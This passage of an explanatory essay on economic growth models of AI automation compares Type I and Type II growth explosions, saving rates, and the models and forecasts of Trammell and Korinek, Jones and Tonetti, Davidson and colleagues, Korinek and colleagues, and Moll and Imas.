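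Their equations support only a weaker conclusion. If human research fell to zero, nobody would complete the second step, and the latest innovator would keep its monopoly forever. Research would then become profitable again, provided that it was profitable before the first step sped up. In the limit, the model becomes the ordinary one-step model at the start of the appendix, which has positive growth.

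Growth can still fall on the way there. For example, suppose output is proportional to the square root of the innovator's product, each innovation doubles productivity, the interest rate is 5%, and a workforce devoted entirely to research would complete the second step at a rate of 3.75% a year. If the first step takes 20 years on average, 34% of people do research during the second step and growth averages 0.71% a year. If the first step takes no time, these figures fall to 22% and 0.58%.

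Aghion and colleagues add that growth could become explosive again if machines did the second step too. Creative destruction limits the reward for research without limiting what research can achieve, so it matters less if governments fund the research. If creative destruction only keeps the growth rate of technology (A) steady, full automation of goods production still leads to a Type I explosion.

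### Too little saving

Benzell objected to assuming a fixed saving rate because automation might reduce the saving that pays for machines. Benzell illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, in which society has advanced robots but stays poor because it invests too little.

Saving would have to fall very far to prevent a Type I explosion. When Y = AK, growth is g + sA − δ, so each doubling of A would have to come with at least a halving of the saving rate s. Trammell and Korinek's reply, that saving won't fall this fast, rests on a standard formula for people who plan ahead. Their consumption grows at roughly

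(return on capital − impatience) / η,

where η (eta) measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. With η at 2 and impatience at 1% a year, a 5% return leads to consumption growth of 2%, and a 21% return leads to 10%. As the return rises further, the saving rate approaches 1/η, or half of output. The exception mentioned earlier corresponds to an η that rises without limit.

Benzell's retirees don't fit this formula. In Edhan and Hellman's *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), automation can continue without any saving from wages once the owners of capital and AI save enough of their income to maintain existing machines and pay for further automation. Automation can help meet this condition even when it lowers output at first, because it shifts income to those owners.

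But Edhan and Hellman assume that the owners save a fixed share of that income. If most of the owners were retirees living off their wealth, Benzell's problem would remain. Trammell and Korinek, however, cite evidence that people who live mainly on income from capital currently save more than people who live mainly on wages.

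## How later models and forecasts use the distinction

Trammell and Korinek adopted the terms Type I and Type II in the 2020 version of their review of growth models. In the September 2025 revision, they instead sort scenarios by typical growth paths, using D for double-exponential growth, H for hyperbolic growth, and a plus sign for growth that becomes permanently faster without accelerating forever. The table gives their main cases. In it, "return" means the return to research from the previous section.

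| What machines take over | Further condition | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | No limit from natural resources | D |
| Production | Resources keep a fixed share of income | + |
| Research | Return below 1 | + |
| Research | Return exactly 1 | D |
| Research | Return above 1 | H |
| Research | Strict limit on doing research in parallel | + |
| Research | Creative destruction limits profits | Unclear |
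| Both | Very weak feedback from research, and resources keep a fixed share | + or D |
| Both | Otherwise | H |

A return of exactly 1 leads to double-exponential growth only because the population grows in this model, and the growth rate of A rises with it. (A note under the original table defines the three cases by a ratio that is undefined at this borderline. This looks like a slip, so the table here follows the condition in the main text.)

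The letters cover less than the original types do, since a path such as exp(t²) is Type I but not double-exponential. The plus sign includes some very fast growth, such as the resource-limited economy from the previous section, in which output grows by 20% a year.

Wages can stagnate or grow rapidly under the same type of explosion. If robots are perfect substitutes for workers, output can grow double-exponentially while wages stagnate. If robots are good but imperfect substitutes, the growing capital stock makes each worker more valuable, and wages also grow double-exponentially, even though labour's share of income goes to zero. Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy in which machines build machines but consumer goods still need labour, which is combined with capital in a Cobb-Douglas production function. Consumption then has a Type I explosion if A keeps rising, and workers keep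 a constant share of income. They set this case aside because it needs an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1.

### Thresholds instead of infinity

Nobody can observe infinite output, so forecasters have mostly asked whether growth will pass some high but finite rate. Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* set the threshold at 30% a year for the whole world. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution had done. World growth is around 3% a year, so a tenfold increase would also bring it to about 30%.

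A threshold is practical because an economy that grows by 30% a year doubles in less than three years, which would matter a great deal whether or not the curve had an asymptote. But the threshold doesn't distinguish between the types. Of the two century-long economies from the first section, the Type II economy passes 30% in year 93 and the Type I economy in year 94. An economy whose growth jumps to 30% and stays there also meets the threshold, although it is neither type. And the economy whose growth started at 2% and whose output became infinite in year 350 would not meet it until year 327.

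The word "explosive" has become ambiguous. It can mean growth above 30%, growth faster than any exponential, or infinite output by some date. Davidson used the first meaning in 2021 and the second in 2026.

### Jones and Tonetti: automation as it has been

Jones and Tonetti begin with the history of automation in the United States. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry has always needed and to judge which of them machines were doing in each decade. Across private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks not yet automated.

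Jones and Tonetti use this to estimate how fast machines improve. With their elasticity of 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year raises measured labour productivity by 1.7%/0.7, or 2.4% a year, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Actual growth in this measure was 2.3%, so people hardly got better at the tasks themselves. They conclude that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the computer industry, the figure was 9.5 points. They also estimate that at least 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity since 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after that year.

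These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the lower bound would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

To simulate future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a stock of ideas that improves machines, with a return to research of 1/3. Machines take over a task when they become cheaper than people. Research uses the same mix of goods as everything else, so automating production automates research to the same degree. In the baseline simulation, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the others, either machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever.

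If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The three scenarios are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task, falls to a low rate if people keep 3% of tasks, and climbs slowly towards 19% a year in the baseline.

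The baseline narrowly misses being an explosion. The counterpart of γ in this model is

Φ = return to research × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1−s)),

where θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which 1% more ideas improves workers and machines, and s is capital's long-run share of income. With θ_L at 0.5, θ_K at 4.13 and s at 36%, Φ is 0.95. Below 1, growth settles at nΦ/(1−Φ), where n is population growth, here 1% a year. This gives the 19%.

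If Φ were exactly 1, the growing population would make the explosion Type I, and above 1 it would be Type II. Φ would pass 1 if capital's share settled above about 38% instead of at 36%, and the share was 42% in the paper's data for 2023. (The paper prints 3.46 for the parameter that sets this share, which would give 41% and a Φ of about 1.1. The reported 36% fits 3.93, the value printed for a neighbouring parameter, so the two are probably swapped.) A difference of two percentage points in capital's share could therefore change the long-run type, though it would hardly affect growth over the next few decades.

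In the other calibration, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Φ is then 2.06, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people keep some tasks forever. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. This is a thought experiment more than a forecast, because the simulated economy already grows 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the historical rate.

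Jones and Tonetti find that even this explosion is slow. The full simulation takes about 40 years to reach infinity, while a single equation with the same Φ and initial growth rate, dX/dt = 0.042X^2.06, takes 23. They attribute the delay to weak links.

### Davidson and co-authors: a network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single stock of ideas with several research sectors that help one another. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who can improve both software and chips. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

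Machines would have to take over only 13% of the tasks that people now do in each sector to bring about explosive growth, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model. This is far less than a model with one research sector implies. Suppose machines start with a third of goods tasks and no research tasks, and the return to research is 1/3. Under the γ condition, they would then have to take on two thirds of the tasks people do in both goods production and research. The network lowers the threshold because research has run into diminishing returns much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

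Growth also rises steeply near the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating another 5% makes it explosive. The formula nΦ/(1−Φ) rises in the same way, giving a growth rate of n when Φ is 0.5, 2n when Φ is 0.67 and 19n when Φ is 0.95. But Davidson and colleagues point out that an economy just past the threshold could still take many decades to reach infinity.

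Their fast result comes from a different simulation, calibrated to recent AI progress. In it, a singularity occurs within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors.

| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.3 | 1 |
| Research | One stock of ideas, with a return of 1/3 | Several linked sectors, with weaker diminishing returns in hardware |
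| Automation | Spreads as machines become cheaper than people | Assumed: all software research and 5% elsewhere |
| Earliest singularity | Shortly before 2060 | Within six years |

The most important difference is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that infinite productivity in everything software now does would raise output by less than 1% if the elasticity is 0.3. The same productivity gain would make output infinite in a Cobb-Douglas economy, where the elasticity is 1.

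Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks could make AI-driven growth trail off, but argue that automation can offset this if it reaches new tasks fast enough.

In the production function from the previous section, when most tasks are already automated and the elasticity is 0.3, capital keeps its share of income only if firms automate the remaining human tasks at 70% of the rate at which machine capacity per worker grows. If capacity grows by 30% a year, they have to automate 21% of the remaining tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti's historical figures for this rate are 1.7% for private business and 4.2% for the computer industry.

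Near a singularity, capacity growth goes to infinity, so the rate of automation must too. The answer to the bottleneck objection is therefore correct, but it requires very fast automation. The six-year simulation leaves bottlenecks out, so it doesn't test whether automation could happen that fast.

### Measuring the automated share of research

Davidson and colleagues write that the quantities in their condition "are all observable", including the share of tasks that machines do. An obvious way to measure this share in research is to count the tasks that AI agents complete without help. Suppose an AI company's agents completed half of a set of research tasks. If that 50% were β, the automated share of research tasks, the company's research would already be far above the 13% threshold.

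But the 50% success rate is not β, because it covers only tasks that somebody chose to give to an agent. Researchers may never hand over the hardest parts of their work, such as deciding which experiments are worth doing. And if a person has to check every result to find the half that succeeded, that person is still doing part of each task.

The success rate also counts tasks without weighting them by importance. In the Cobb-Douglas model, β is the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when machine input rises by 1%. If research labs pay for machines and people according to what they contribute, β equals the machines' share of research costs. Spending is therefore a better guide to β than success rates are. If a company spent $2,000 a day on AI for each researcher and $3,000 a day on the researcher, AI would account for 40% of their combined cost. That figure would still leave out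 the computers that run experiments, which also belong in β, and it would cover only one company's research.

An average can be particularly misleading when the elasticity is below 1. If agents succeed at 80% of tasks that involve analysing results but only 20% of those that involve designing experiments, and the two kinds are equally common, the average is 50%. But if both kinds are essential, the weaker one limits progress. The success rate shouldn't be used in the equation without adjustment, but a rise in it would still be evidence about the speed of automation, on which the reply to the bottleneck objection depends.

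### Forecasts for the next few years

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) presents three scenarios for the US economy, without probabilities. By 2030, GDP is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

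The 15% follows mainly from assumptions about how quickly AI spreads. In the extreme scenario, AI can help with half of all work by 2030, and firms use it for 60% of that work, which is 30% of all work or almost half of cognitive work. Where firms use AI, it cuts costs by more than half. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the chapter that introduced the two types, but the new model "cannot generate the singularities" of the old one. In the new model, ideas make people more productive but don't speed up automation. Any effect of AI improving itself is already included in the assumed path of AI progress. Research contributes little by 2030, and even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher than it would have been without AI.

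AI in the model can also never do more than the 62% of work that is cognitive. If the model ran past 2030, the remaining human work would eventually limit output, and growth would be neither Type I nor Type II. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

Growth of 15% in 2030 would not confirm an explosion of either type. Suppose growth was 2% at the start of 2024 and 15% at the start of 2030. If growth follows a hyperbola through these two rates, which is Type II, it becomes infinite before the end of 2030. If the growth rate instead rises by a constant 40% a year, which is Type I, it reaches about 80% in 2035. Growth could also stay at 15%, which is neither type.

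In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) are sceptical about growth rates this high. They cite predictions by people in the AI industry that range from growth of 10–15% a year to an economy that doubles annually in the 2030s. Moll and Imas call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

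They recommend thinking about levels of income first. Doubling today's income in 15 years sounds like a lot but requires growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, and they accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion in output. They doubt that the necessary assumptions will all hold:

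- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods that machines make, instead of on goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second assumption resembles the weak-link argument. The last assumption is not strictly necessary, because Y = AK allows double-digit growth even with constant technology. The first three are harder to dismiss, particularly over a decade.

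Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their forecast is compatible with either type of explosion later. In Jones and Tonetti's computer calibration, growth stays below 10% until about 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. In their private-business calibration, growth is still only 2.5% in 2075, but it eventually explodes if machines take over every task. However, if AI had taken over all software research and 5% of other work by 2035, growth below 10% until 2041 would rule out the kind of singularity within six years that Davidson and colleagues simulate.
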